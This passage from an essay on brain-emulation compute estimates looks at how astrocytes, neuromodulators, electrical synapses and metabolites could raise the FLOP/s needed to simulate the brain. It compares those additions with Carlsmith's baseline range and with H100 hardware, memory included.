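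Diffuseness is a better reason than slowness to expect a signal to add little computing power, because a signal that is the same everywhere in a region has fewer independent values. Even then, as the neuromodulator example shows, the signal can add computation in the cells that receive it. So both properties are good reasons to expect a signal to add less computing power, but neither limits how much it could add.

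A more serious objection is that a simulation might have to update slow variables as often as fast ones. Carlsmith lists this among the ways his range could be too low, and it follows from Marder's point that processes at different speeds affect each other. Updating one astrocyte variable per synapse every millisecond would raise the computing power needed for those variables from between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP/s to between 10^18 and 10^19. Some simulations of simple neurons need steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to reproduce how the neurons synchronise, and with steps that short, the astrocyte variables would need 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s. But Eliasmith's large brain models, which recognise digits and complete number sequences, typically use steps of one millisecond.

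Fast and slow processes can interact without sharing a time step. In the toy CaMKII switch described earlier, a pulse of calcium takes about 29 seconds to push the enzyme past its threshold. A program that updated the enzyme 10 times a second would mistime the switch by about a tenth of a second, which matters only if something else depends on the exact moment. Sandberg and Bostrom sensibly suggest keeping such errors smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation behaves in a way the original brain might have.

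This approach would fail if tiny, fast details in the brain kept changing the large, slow ones. Sandberg and Bostrom compare two physical systems. In a laser, the growth and decay of the light follow simple rules that leave out the individual atoms. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small eddies too. They call the first situation scale separation, and say that emulation depends on finding at least one scale in the brain where it holds, which they present as an assumption. There is some evidence for scale separation in small circuits, such as the one that produces the crab's stomach rhythm, which simplified models reproduce with many different settings. Marder's concern about smooth transitions is a reason not to assume that it holds for everything those circuits do.

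### Counting parts and matching performance

All of these figures estimate the computing power needed to simulate the brain's parts, but a computer might match the brain's performance without simulating them. In Carlsmith's example, counting a V100 chip's transistors gave an estimate of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, while the chip actually performs 10^14 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also describes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor that ran at about a million cycles per second. The simulation, by Michael Steil and others, reached about 1,000 cycles per second on a computer running at about a billion, so each simulated cycle took about a million of the computer's own. Someone who only wanted to play Donkey Kong could use a program that tracked the state of the game without simulating the transistors.

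The comparison with a graphics chip is a strong argument against treating a count of molecules as a minimum, but it is less useful as a correction factor. Dividing the metabolite estimate of 10^25 by 200,000, the factor by which the transistor count overshot, gives 5 × 10^19, still 500 times the top of the baseline range. Dividing the estimate of 10^20, which assumed a slower update rate, by the same factor gives 5 × 10^14, well inside that range. There is also no particular reason to expect that factor to be the same for the brain and a graphics chip.

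In at least one artificial network, adding an astrocyte took almost no extra computation. *Increasing Liquid State Machine Performance with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics Organized by Astrocyte-modulated Plasticity* (2021) describes a network of 8,784 input and spiking units that classifies handwritten digits. The network performed better when the researchers added one astrocyte unit, which used the same kind of equation as a neuron. The astrocyte had 8,784 connections, 0.78% as many as the neurons had among themselves, and the improvement remained when the researchers removed 90% of the astrocyte's connections. The brain has proportionally far more astrocytes, about one for every five neurons on the figures above. But if each needed as much computation as a neuron, they would add only 20% to the computation for the neurons' firing decisions.

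We can't infer how many variables a model of a real astrocyte needs from one useful astrocyte in a digit classifier. Building the same model at two levels of detail would be a better test. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) recommends this for networks of spiking neurons, which researchers often replace with equations for a population's average activity. If spike timing and differences between neurons don't change the results of interest, the extra detail mostly just adds computation. If they do, comparing the two models shows where the simpler one fails. Researchers could compare astrocyte models with one compartment and with 1,000 in the same way, on a task that the real circuit is known to perform.

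### The additions compared

The table compares the additions with the middle of the baseline range, 10^15 FLOP/s, and with its top, 10^17 FLOP/s. A value of 1 means that including the signal would double the baseline estimate.

| Signal and main assumption | FLOP/s | Relative to the middle | Relative to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrocytes, one variable per cell | 2 × 10^13 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Astrocytes, 1,000 compartments per cell | 2 × 10^15 | 2 | 0.02 |
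| Astrocytes, one variable per synapse | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10 to 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Astrocytes, with links between branches for memory | 3 × 10^17 to 10^19 | 300 to 10,000 | 3 to 100 |
| Neuromodulators, 0.1 mm cubes, including neurons' responses | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Neuromodulators, 0.01 mm cubes | 10^16 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Electrical synapses, simplified, every millisecond | 4 × 10^15 | 4 | 0.04 |
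| Electrical synapses, realistic, every 50 microseconds | 2 × 10^17 | 200 | 2 |
| Electric fields, 0.1 mm cubes | 10^13 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Electric fields, 0.01 mm cubes | 10^16 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Molecules, Bhalla's estimate | 10^17 | 100 | 1 |
| Metabolites, 10 updates per second | 10^20 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Metabolites, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 | 10^10 | 10^8 |
| Proteins, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^26 | 10^11 | 10^9 |

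If astrocytes have 1,000 compartments each, the coarse cubes are enough for neuromodulators and fields, and simplified electrical synapses will do, the signals together add about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That would raise the middle estimate about sevenfold but the top estimate by only 6%.

The practical effect of such a change depends on the hardware. When Carlsmith published his range in 2020, the available hardware included the V100 chip, which performed 10^14 FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in AI, so one H100 matches the middle of the baseline range.

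| Total multiplied by | H100s needed, from the middle of the range | H100s needed, from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

Doubling the total would make little difference to anyone who can afford the first chip. Multiplying it by 100 would mean using a small cluster instead of one chip, or a large data centre instead of a cluster, and companies already run systems of both sizes. Multiplying it by a million would take as much computing power as the largest AI data centres of 2026 if the middle estimate is right, and about a hundred times more than that if the top estimate is right.

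These comparisons count only arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the speed of moving data between chips, rather than raw processing, are now the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. Adding one astrocyte variable per synapse would require the arithmetic capacity of 10 to 100 H100s. But at one byte each, the variables would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing them would take 1,250 to 12,500 H100s.
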